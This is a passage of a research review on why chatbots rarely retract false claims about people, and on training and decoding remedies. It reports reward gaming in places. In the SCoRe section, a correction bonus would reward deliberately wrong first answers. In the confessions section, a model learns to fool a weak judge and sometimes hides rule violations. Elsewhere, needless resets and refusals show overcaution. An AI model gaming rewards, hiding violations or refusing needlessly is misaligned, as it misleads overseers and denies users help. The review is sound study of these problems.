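Larger commercial models have improved on related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which a model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. ChatGPT made a similar error in the Walters conversation when it claimed to have read a document it couldn't open. OpenAI also reran conversations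 in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and Astra was much less likely than Sol to repeat them. But avoiding more errors doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to take back the ones it still makes.

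## Can training teach a model to retract?

Models often fail to correct errors even when they have the facts they need. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning made small models retract far more wrong names, but also some right ones. The training in *Contextual Drag* only partly undid the effect of a wrong draft. Other researchers have put corrections into the training text, or rewarded models for fixing, admitting or avoiding errors. Researchers tested only one of the methods below on writing biographies of real people, and that method prevents false claims rather than teaching a model to withdraw them.

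### Why models get little practice

Much of a model's training text is published writing. As Ye, Xu and colleagues point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), people who notice a mistake in an article usually delete it, so the text rarely contains an error followed by its correction.

Tsui found that the example conversations used to turn a model into a chatbot almost never include corrections either, so they don't make up for this. By contrast, the typical example had 30 correcting words, such as "wait", in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Tsui suggests that human preferences add to the problem, because people favour polished answers over ones with visible corrections.

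Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers. Li, Chen and colleagues note in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) that most of this training scores a single reply and treats the earlier conversation as fixed. Suppose a chatbot scores well for a fluent reply claiming that Nora Velling resigned in 2009, then invents an audit two replies later to fit that claim. If the training scored only the first reply, the invented audit would not lower its score.

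Training on single replies can improve a model's first answers without making it good at checking them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, this way in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model then solved 61.8% of mathematics problems on the first attempt, up from 52.6%, but 59.4% after they asked it to look for errors and try again.

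### Putting corrections in the training text

Ye and colleagues wrote a program that generates school-style mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. Each step names the next quantity to calculate, and the most common mistake is to name one that can't be calculated yet. The program inserted such mistakes into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. At the highest setting, every step had a 50% chance of a mistake.

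The researchers trained models from scratch on this text and compared them with models trained on the same amount of error-free text. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy was 78% for the models trained on error-free text and about 95% for the others.

Detecting a mistake was much easier than fixing it. When a model trained only on correct solutions made a mistake, a simple detector could often find signs of it in the model's activations. But using the detector to back up and try again raised accuracy on the same problems only from 78% to 80%.

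The timing of the correction training also mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free text and fine-tuned it on corrections, adjusting relatively few of its parameters. This didn't improve accuracy significantly. Retraining all the parameters worked, but it took about as much text as the original training.

Tsui got a much better result from the same light fine-tuning. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This shrank the model's blind spot, the gap between how often it corrects a user's error and how often it corrects the same error in its own message, by 76%. Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, but the test problems were mostly mathematical, so the improvement carried over to a new subject.

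The two results may be compatible. Llama was trained on a lot of ordinary text, which must include some corrections, and adding the word "Wait" was enough to make it correct many errors without further training. Ye's models had not been trained on any corrections. The tests also differed, since Tsui planted errors for the model to fix and Ye measured accuracy on new problems. Neither experiment shows whether a model would learn to withdraw a claim about a person when it has no facts to check the claim against.

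### Erasing a bad start

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues gave models a way to discard what they had written. The model can produce a special reset marker in the middle of a reply and start again. The software then shows the user only the text after the marker.

The training had two stages:

- First, the researchers cut off an unsafe response at a point where a safety classifier had flagged it. They trained the model to continue with the reset marker and a safe response.
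- Then they gave the model pairs of responses and trained it to prefer one of each pair. It learned to prefer an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe response over a response that was unsafe throughout. To discourage needless resets, they also trained it to prefer a safe response over one that started safely, reset, and became unsafe.

After both stages of training, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after the same two stages without resets. The first stage alone had little effect, because the model reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests.

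Sel, Keshava and colleagues extended this in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2025) by rewarding a model for recovering from unsafe text it had produced itself. One marker identifies the type of violation and another sets how far to back up, so the model can keep the acceptable part of its reply. A chatbot correcting a biography would need something similar to remove the resignation and keep Velling's real job.

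But a reset works only inside a reply that the user hasn't seen. If the chatbot described the resignation two messages ago, the user has already read the claim, and the chatbot needs to tell them it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also warn that false claims may be harder for a model to recognise than unsafe text.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

The best-known use of reinforcement learning for self-correction is SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method. The model solves a problem, receives a message that there might be an error, and tries again. The message doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right.

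The researchers first tried simpler training in which the model copied examples of corrections. The table shows the results on 500 mathematics problems, as percentages of all 500.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Copying its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
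| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Copying wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections changed too many right answers. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged solved this problem, but the model then corrected fewer errors or none. The corrections it learned to copy also came from an earlier version of the model, so as training went on, it got better at correcting that version's errors and worse at correcting its own new ones.

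SCoRe therefore uses fresh attempts from the model throughout, in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. Without this stage, the model soon learned to give its best answer first and leave it alone. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of the second attempt − score of the first attempt)

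A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of α, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong gets no adjustment.

The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first attempts, up from 9.5%. Its second attempts improved mostly because its first attempts were better and it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On a programming test, its score rose more between attempts, from 52.4% to 64.6%.

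Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, and later rounds can do harm. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024) reports that a model answering questions about images did worse after three rounds of self-correction than on its first attempt. Later methods therefore train over more rounds. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) scores each attempt at a program with software tests and adds up the rewards across attempts. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) trains models together, one to give feedback and another to revise its answer.

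All these methods need a way to score answers during training. Software can check a program or a mathematical answer, but checking a claim about a town councillor may require her council's minutes.

### Practising on planted errors

In a conversation about Velling, nobody tells the chatbot there might be an error. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues studied this situation in *Pigeonholing* (2026), using ten models and tasks ranging from coding to social reasoning. They put a wrong answer in either the user's message or the assistant's. In the second case, the user then asked the same question again without objecting. Sometimes they repeated the question and the wrong answer up to ten times.

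On problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% in accuracy when the error was in the assistant's messages and 39% when it was in the user's. Seven smaller models answered difficult science questions with four options, and after ten repetitions, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers were the planted one. Each question has three wrong options, so that share would be about a third if the planted answer had no influence.

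The researchers then trained three of the small models by reinforcement learning on questions with wrong answers planted earlier in the conversation, rewarding them for answering correctly anyway. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers after three planted assistant errors, both for this training and for the same training without planted errors.

| Model | Science and general knowledge: ordinary training | Science and general knowledge: with planted errors | Social reasoning: ordinary training | Social reasoning: with planted errors |
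|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.5 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.8 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 58.4 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Some of the gains appeared on question sets that the models hadn't trained on. But every planted answer in these tests was wrong, so a model could have improved partly by learning to avoid whatever answer was already in the conversation.

The training helped much less with errors the models made themselves. When the models attempted each question three times in a row, training with planted errors raised accuracy over ordinary training by eight percentage points in one comparison and by two points or less in the other five. Nam and colleagues explain that the training protects an ability the model already has. A model that couldn't answer a question to begin with won't get it right by ignoring its earlier attempt.

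The reward also didn't depend on whether the model admitted the earlier error. A chatbot trained this way might correctly say in its third reply that Velling served until 2014, without mentioning that its first reply said she resigned in 2009. The user would then have two contradictory accounts.

### Rewarding an honest report

Under an ordinary reward, admitting an error can lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists what its answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did so, and notes any uncertainties.

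A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. Hiding a failure therefore doesn't increase the model's reward in training. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge. The model learned to fool this judge with its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it had broken its instructions in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

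Almost all the missed confessions involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed, which limits how much confessions can help with biography. A chatbot with no internal sign that the resignation is false can leave it out of a confession without being dishonest. The confession also covers only the latest answer, so a confession about the audit answer might not mention the resignation claimed two replies earlier. OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Someone would still have to pass the admission on to the user.

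### Rewarding "I don't know"

A chatbot that declines to answer has no false claim to retract later. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This scoring removes the incentive for models to guess, which Kalai and colleagues describe.

The training compares several of the model's answers to the same question and makes those that score above average more likely. If one answer is wrong (−1) and another declines (0), the model learns to decline. If most of the answers are right, declining scores below average and becomes less likely. A reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know" can't teach the model to decline rather than answer wrongly.

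The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Copying "I don't know" on questions it couldn't answer | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

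The neutral reward cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced right answers by only about one per hundred questions. The drop in right answers was larger for Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Copying "I don't know" made Llama decline to answer almost as often, but Llama lost many more right answers.

These were single questions. Li and colleagues rewarded a model for declining to answer in whole conversations, where a user reveals a mathematics or programming problem piece by piece. In some conversations, the user never provides all the pieces, and the model then scores a point only if its last reply declines to answer. Training starts with complete problems, then moves to conversations with two pieces and gradually to longer ones. The model's own replies stay in the context, so a bad early guess can make it miss the final reward.

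This training raised the rate at which models correctly declined to answer from 33.5% to 73.4%. Their score on problems revealed piece by piece also rose, from 62.6% to 75.1%. But the training rewards only the last reply, which doesn't have to withdraw an earlier guess. By analogy, a chatbot could decline to say what Velling's audit found without correcting its earlier claim that she resigned.

### A test on biographies

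In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues examined the example answers used for fine-tuning as a possible cause of invented details. If an example contains facts that a model doesn't know, copying it teaches the model to state details confidently without knowing them, so the researchers removed those facts before training.

For each factual claim in an example, a second model wrote five questions, and the model being trained answered each one twice. The claim stayed in if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The second model then rewrote the example without the failed claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the factual claims passed for Qwen3 4B.

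The researchers then asked the model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training examples | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| Without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Supported claims fell by half, and the model declined to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues found that almost all of these refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up.

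The paper also reports that the FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but its version of the metric counts a refusal as completely accurate. Without the refusals, the average is about 52. When the model did answer, over 40% of its claims had no support. The test included no follow-up questions.

### Apologising by reflex

A model can learn to retract too often as well as too rarely. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama to reset, it did so in 49.9% of the safety tests, although the comparison model gave unsafe responses in only 5.2%. They conclude that it sometimes reset after a harmless start. Outside the safety tests, it almost never reset. Making the reset marker less probable can reduce needless resets, but a strong adjustment doubled the rate of unsafe responses.

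A needless retraction about a person does more harm than a needless reset, which delays the user by about a second. After a needless retraction, the user may stop believing something true. For instance, if a chatbot withdrew its correct statement that Velling served until 2014, the story about her resignation would seem more plausible.

The mix of true and false claims in training affects the risk that a chatbot learns to withdraw claims by reflex. Suppose it earns a point for withdrawing a false claim and loses a point for withdrawing a true one. If half the claims are false, a chatbot that withdraws every claim averages zero. If 90% are false, it averages 0.8 points per claim, so training rewards withdrawing everything. A heavier penalty for withdrawing true claims would help, as would more examples of true claims.

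### Learning to err first

Training on errors and corrections could also teach a model to make the errors. Ye and colleagues found little sign of this. When the training text had a 20% chance of an error at each step, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The right step was still the most likely continuation, and the model usually chose it. At a 50% error rate, it went back two to four times per problem. They could reduce this by masking the errors, so that the model read them but didn't learn to produce them.

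Masking barely affected accuracy in mathematics, but the case for it is stronger in biography. Ye's program chose its errors at random from many possibilities, so no single error became likely. Invented stories about people may be less varied. A model trained on many corrected stories about misspent funds might learn to produce the accusation, and a user could read it before the correction appeared. Zhang and colleagues masked their unsafe text for a similar reason.

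SCoRe's bonus creates a different incentive. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. With α at 2, the scores for both attempts add up as follows:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model would get the highest total reward by answering wrongly on purpose at first and then correcting itself. There was no sign of this in mathematics, where 60.0% of first attempts were right both with and without the bonus for corrections. In programming, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, which is too small a change to mean much. The risk could be greater in a longer conversation, which offers more chances to earn the bonus. A safer reward system would never give more for correcting a false claim than for avoiding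 it.

### What training on biographies would need

The table shows how far each test was from a conversation about a real person.

| Method | Subject of the tests | Several turns? | The model's own errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in the original training text (Ye and colleagues) | Artificial mathematics problems | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on corrections (Tsui) | Mostly mathematics | No | No, planted |
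| Reset marker (Zhang and colleagues) | Unsafe requests | No | Yes |
| SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) | Mathematics and programming | Two attempts | Yes |
| Planted errors (Nam and colleagues) | Science, general knowledge and social reasoning | Yes | Mostly planted |
| Confessions (OpenAI) | Rule-breaking, including hallucination | Latest answer only | Yes |
| Neutral reward for declining (Wei and colleagues) | Factual questions | No | First answers only |
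| Declining over a conversation (Li and colleagues) | Mathematics and programming | Yes | Yes |
| Removing unknown facts (Becker and colleagues) | Biographies and other topics | No | First answers only |

Combining parts of these methods might come closer to teaching retraction. A model could hold conversations about well-documented people, and a checker could mark which of its claims were true. Training would then reward a final account that withdrew the false claims and any details that depended on them, but kept the true claims. The model would train on errors in its own replies, which Nam's planted answers didn't cover.

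Public records can't provide the right answer for someone as obscure as Velling, but Becker's recall test might be a substitute. If a model gives different accounts of her resignation when the question is reworded, training could reward it for saying that it has no basis for the claim. This would miss false stories that the model recalls consistently, and it would penalise the model for stating true facts that it recalls only sometimes.

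## What can be done without retraining the model?

A company that builds its service on someone else's model usually can't retrain it. It can still change what the model reads before each reply, check a reply before the user sees it, adjust how the software picks words, or add a search tool. Users can't do most of this, but they can start a new conversation.

### Giving the model less of its own text

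If a false claim in one reply leads to more in the next, an obvious remedy is to remove it from the context. Huang and colleagues found that blanking out all the chatbot's earlier replies lowered quality modestly. They also tried two milder cuts. One replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary by the same model, and the other kept only the latest question and reply. Both used about an eighth as much context as the full history. On overall quality, each did about as well as the full history for three of the four models, although the researchers treated fairly small gaps as negligible.

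Shorter histories work partly because many messages don't depend on the earlier conversation. Of the users' later messages, 36.4% made sense on their own, 30.5% gave specific feedback on a reply, and 33.1% referred back to the conversation without such feedback, as in "And does George like it too?"

The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written to real users' messages and check whether GPT-5.2's earlier replies had harmed them. It found harm in 104 replies (14%). Most often, GPT-5.2 had continued with an earlier task or assumption after the user had moved on. In 27 replies (about 4%), GPT-5.2 repeated a false fact from an earlier reply or treated it as true. This is a rare estimate of how often false claims carry over in everyday conversations, but it covers all sorts of subjects and relies on one model's judgement.

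Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases of the three most common kinds of harm, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems disappeared. Some might have gone away on a second attempt anyway, but the length of the context evidently wasn't the main cause.

One of their examples closely resembles elaboration. A user asked how much John would earn by selling planks from an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B assumed that the trunk was ten inches wide and calculated its volume. Over the next four replies, it used that volume to work out the number of logs, the number of planks and the earnings of $97.80. The model reached the right answer, $96, when its earlier replies were left out.

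In another example, GPT-5.2 credited a paper to three economists who hadn't written it, but named no authors when its earlier replies were left out. The researchers suspect that the names came from a different study the model had drawn on earlier in the conversation.

### When a follow-up needs the missing reply

Suppose the chatbot's last reply described Nora Velling's years on the council, and the user asks, "What did she do next?" If the software has deleted that reply, the model can infer from the user's first message that "she" is Velling, but not what "next" refers to. It might repeat part of her life story or invent a different career to continue from. Keeping the latest reply avoids this, but that reply may contain the false claim.

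The software could rewrite a follow-up question so that it stands alone, as long as the new wording doesn't repeat an unverified claim from the chatbot's earlier answers. For example, if the chatbot has said without evidence that a councillor resigned over library funds, the rewritten question should say "after she left the council" and not "after she resigned over the library funds".

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a more careful way to remove replies. Before the chatbot answers, a second model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and describes what the user wants. It then compares the chatbot's earlier replies with that description. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a restatement of any earlier work that the analyser marked as correct.

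The researchers tested this on 107 problems in which a simulated user asks for a database query and reveals the details piece by piece.

| What the model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1 |
| The user's messages only | 69.2 |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 47.7 to 53.3 |
| The rebuilt request | 75.7 |

The summaries did no better than the full conversation because they preserved the chatbot's mistakes. An accurate summary of a reply about Velling's resignation, for example, would still include the resignation. When the instructions didn't ask the summarising model to look for errors, it pointed out none in 340 summaries. Huang and colleagues had better results with summaries, but they judged overall quality, and much of the benefit came from shorter, more focused answers.

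Deleting replies failed when the chatbot had to use tools. In simulated calls to a telephone company's support line, every model scored zero without its earlier messages, because those messages contained the results of its diagnostic checks. With the full conversation, three of those models scored between 68% and 79%, and the new method didn't improve on that. If a chatbot had searched the web for Velling, deleting its replies could also delete the pages it had found.

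Another drawback for biography is that the method removes true statements along with false ones. When the researchers planted one true and one false statement in the chatbot's replies, rebuilding the request removed the false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but it also removed most of the true ones. For Velling, it might remove her real job as well as the invented scandal.

It also treats the user's messages as the standard of truth. That works for a database query, where users decide what they want, but a user asking about Velling has no special knowledge of her life and may have taken the story from the chatbot's first reply. If the user writes "What did the audit find?", the analyser will record the audit's findings as the information to provide, so the false claim would survive even if the software deleted every reply that contained it.

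### Checking claims without the draft

Instead of deleting earlier text, a system can check each new reply before the user sees it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model do this for itself in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
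3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft using those answers.

In the strictest versions, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't include the draft. If it could see the draft, it might copy the false claim and appear to confirm it.

Suppose a draft makes four claims about Velling, of which only the first is true. The check might go like this:

| Claim in the draft | Question | Answer without the draft | Effect on the final reply |
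|---|---|---|---|
| She was a town councillor | What public office did Nora Velling hold? | Town councillor | The claim stays |
| She left the council in 2009 | When did Nora Velling leave the council? | 2014 | The date changes |
| She was the library's treasurer | Who was the library's treasurer in 2009? | Somebody else | The claim goes |
| The audit report came out in March 2009 | When did the library's audit report come out in 2009? | March | The false claim stays |

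The last question fails because the model wrote it with the draft in its context, so the question presupposes that the invented audit took place. "What is known about the library's finances in 2009?" would have been safer.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested their method on biographies, using Llama 65B and an automated version of FActScore, which measures how many facts in a biography have support.

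| Method | FActScore (%) | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft visible | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a separate step to compare answers with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

On these averages, the full method cut unsupported facts from about seven per biography to three and a half and lost only about half a supported fact. Hiding the draft accounted for 2.9 points of the improvement, and the separate comparison accounted for 7.7.

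Hiding earlier text had a much larger effect in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*. When the analyser, which works out what the user wants, was shown the chatbot's replies, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on a small set of mathematics problems and from 53% to 11% on a set of programming problems. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap.

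Separate questions help only if the model has the facts. Llama 65B often had them. When it listed people with a given profession and birthplace, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. For someone as obscure as Velling, the second answer would be another guess. If the model chose at random among five years, the two guesses would differ 80% of the time, so the check would usually catch the invented date. It would miss a false date that the model gives every time. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly objects that the method can confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, so it adds retrieved documents.

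### Flagging invented names as they appear

Other methods check for invented details while the model is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read a model's activations at each token and estimate whether a name, date or citation was invented. Their test questions asked for long answers on many subjects, including the lives of famous people.

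The best probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which adds small trained components to the model, caught 72% of the invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. A simpler probe that leaves the model unchanged caught 65% at the same rate of false flags.

Warnings are more reliable when more of the details are false. Suppose a biography has 20 names and dates, five of them invented, and a probe flags 70% of the invented ones and 10% of the real ones. On average, it would flag 3.5 invented details and 1.5 real ones. If only one detail were invented, it would flag an average of 0.7 invented details and 1.9 real ones, so most of the warnings would be wrong.

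The researchers also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" when the risk looked high. On short factual questions, doing this often enough to meaningfully reduce errors also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider that loss too large for general use, though it may be more acceptable when the alternative is a false accusation against a private person.

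The probes are also limited in detecting defamation because they look mainly for things that don't exist, while many false claims link real people and organisations in false ways. For example, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Mark Walters, a real person, had held a post at the Second Amendment Foundation, a real organisation. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes sometimes flag such claims, although the probes weren't designed to.

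A warning could also come early enough to stop a chatbot from elaborating on a false claim within the same reply. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a monitor that usually raises an alarm within one or two tokens of the start of an error. It caught 68.4% of the tokens in invented names and similar details, and 71.8% of the tokens it flagged were part of such details. Stopping at the alarm would have avoided an average of about 18 tokens in each false answer. According to the paper, anyone using the monitor this way would also need to measure how often it interrupts a good reply.

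Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a probe to flag claims, then had Gemma 3 12B reconsider each one in a separate context and choose whether to keep, retract or correct it. The software then put the result into the answer, and the model continued from there. This reduced false claims by roughly 31% without further training. Training the model to make better corrections increased the reduction to 58%.

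In the trained version, the corrections helped mostly by reducing false claims later in the same answer, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points. The corrected claims themselves accounted for only 13. Part of this may be caution, since the model also made slightly fewer claims overall. Leaving a visible correction in the context may therefore also reduce false claims in later replies, although the researchers tested only single answers. The system missed 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones the system caught.

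A probe can detect an error without providing a way to fix it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on trivia answers from seven small models, then pushed the models' activations along the direction each probe had found. This corrected none of the wrong answers, but they pushed at only one layer and one point in the text, so a broader intervention might do better. Steering did make Yang and Jia's models retract their answers, but a model can retract an answer without giving the correct one.

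In the five largest of the seven models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better warning sign than the probe. Obeso and colleagues found the reverse for long answers, using larger models and far more training examples. A probe may therefore be worth using for a full biography but not for a one-line reply.

### Weakening the pull of earlier dialogue

The software can also change how much the conversation influences each word. Many such methods build on contrastive decoding, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines as choosing the next token by a weighted difference between two sets of scores. For example, one set might come from a clear picture and the other from a blurred copy, and the difference shows what the picture contributes.

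The study closest to the problem of compounding claims is *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models questions about a picture, with no earlier conversation and then after a planted reply that described the picture falsely. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 15% after the false description. An unrelated exchange lowered its accuracy only to 65%, and a correct description raised it to 89%.

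Their remedy computes each word's score twice, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it, and combines the two:

combined score = α × (score without the dialogue) + (1 − α) × (score with the dialogue)

Suppose the model uses the same method to answer when Velling left the council. With the dialogue, "2009" scores 5 and "2014" scores 2. Without it, "2009" scores 1 and "2014" scores 3. If α is 0.5, the combined scores are 3 for "2009" and 2.5 for "2014", so the model still writes "2009". If α is 0.7, they are 2.2 and 2.7, so it writes "2014". In the experiment, the software set α higher when the picture made more difference to the answer.

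The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the memory test, the model had to recall a number from its own earlier reply.

| Model | Question alone | After a false description | The same, with the remedy | Memory test: ordinary decoding | Memory test: with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.2 | 15.0 | 32.8 | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.5 | 7.8 | 22.5 | 96.8 | 90.9 |
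| ShareGPT4V | 71.8 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 95.2 | 94.5 |

The remedy at least doubled accuracy after a false description and did little harm to memory, but it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Telling the models to answer from the picture didn't help. These models are old, and even in 2024 the stronger GPT-4V lost only about 8 points.

Conversations about people usually don't include a picture, so without the dialogue the model would have only the question and its stored facts. Those might be enough for John P. Hale, whose college GPT-4 gave correctly in a new conversation, but not for Velling. No published study appears to have tried this kind of decoding on facts about people.

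Related methods have other aims. *Residual Decoding* (2026) also uses a "history" to reduce errors about pictures, but that history is the model's earlier token predictions rather than earlier messages. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tests whether a text-only method that penalises wording similar to recent messages stops chatbots talking to each other from converging on the same ideas. In a biography, this penalty might replace one invented story with another and make the chatbot less likely to repeat true facts. *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026) tries to make voice assistants follow earlier dialogue more closely, because users also complain when an assistant forgets what they said. Weakening the influence of every earlier message would make that problem worse.

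### What a search fixes and what it leaves

Search helps most when the model never learned the facts, a problem the other methods cannot solve. In the biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, PerplexityAI, which could search, beat their self-checking model on the rarest facts but not on more common ones. In longer conversations, search greatly reduced invented references in *HalluHard*, and supplying documents reduced contradictions in the small model that Chen and colleagues tested.

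A genuine page can be about the wrong person. Suppose another Nora Velling ran a library in a different town and resigned in 2009. A chatbot could combine the two women, and a checker that looked up the claims separately would find a real page for each claim. No published test appears to have measured how often this happens. A sensible safeguard would be to accept a page only if it matches something already established about the person, such as her town and the years she served.

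Sources on private people also tend to give few details. The council's minutes might list Velling until 2014 without explaining why she left. If the user asks why, the chatbot may invent a reason and cite the minutes, which are a real document about the right person. A link is therefore not enough, as the results from *HalluHard* showed, and someone has to check that the page contains the particular detail.

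The earlier conversation can also distort the search. If the software turns "What did the audit find?" into a search for "Nora Velling library audit 2009", it will look for evidence of the invented story and may find another library's audit. A search for "Nora Velling town council" would be more likely to find the minutes.

Automated checking with web search is useful but unreliable. To label their training data, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and similar detail in a text. They tested this checker on passages based on Wikipedia in which they had planted 904 errors. It missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they hadn't changed. It may do worse on claims about private people, most of whom don't have a Wikipedia article.

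### Asking again in a new conversation

A user can apply the main idea of Chain-of-Verification manually by opening a new conversation and asking the key question without mentioning the earlier answer. For Velling, the question would be "How did Nora Velling's time on the council end?", with the name of her town added. If the chatbot has a memory feature that carries information between conversations, the user should turn it off first.

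An open question such as "When did she resign?" is a better check than "Did she resign in 2009?", which repeats the claim. In experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues, yes-or-no checks left more wrong names in lists than open questions did, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

The best evidence that starting a new conversation helps comes from the snowballing experiments, in which GPT-4 rejected most of its own supporting claims, including many about real senators, when asked about them separately. The false story about Walters also didn't come back in new conversations, but the persistent errors in Tran's trivia study did.

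A different answer is therefore more informative than a matching one. If the model gives 2014 in the new conversation, at least one of the dates is wrong, and the user knows to look for the minutes. If it gives 2009 again, the date may be right, or the model may make the same mistake every time. Asking several times helps only with errors that vary between conversations. A false date that the model gives in one new conversation in five would appear in three out of three less than 1% of the time, but a false date that it always gives would appear in all three.

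The new conversation also has to be free of the false claims from the old one. In one log that Huang and colleagues studied, a chatbot failed several times to fix a program, and the user gave up and asked it for a passage, including the code, to paste into a new chat and continue there. If the chat had been about a person's biography, a passage like that would have carried the invented resignation into the new chat as part of the user's own message.
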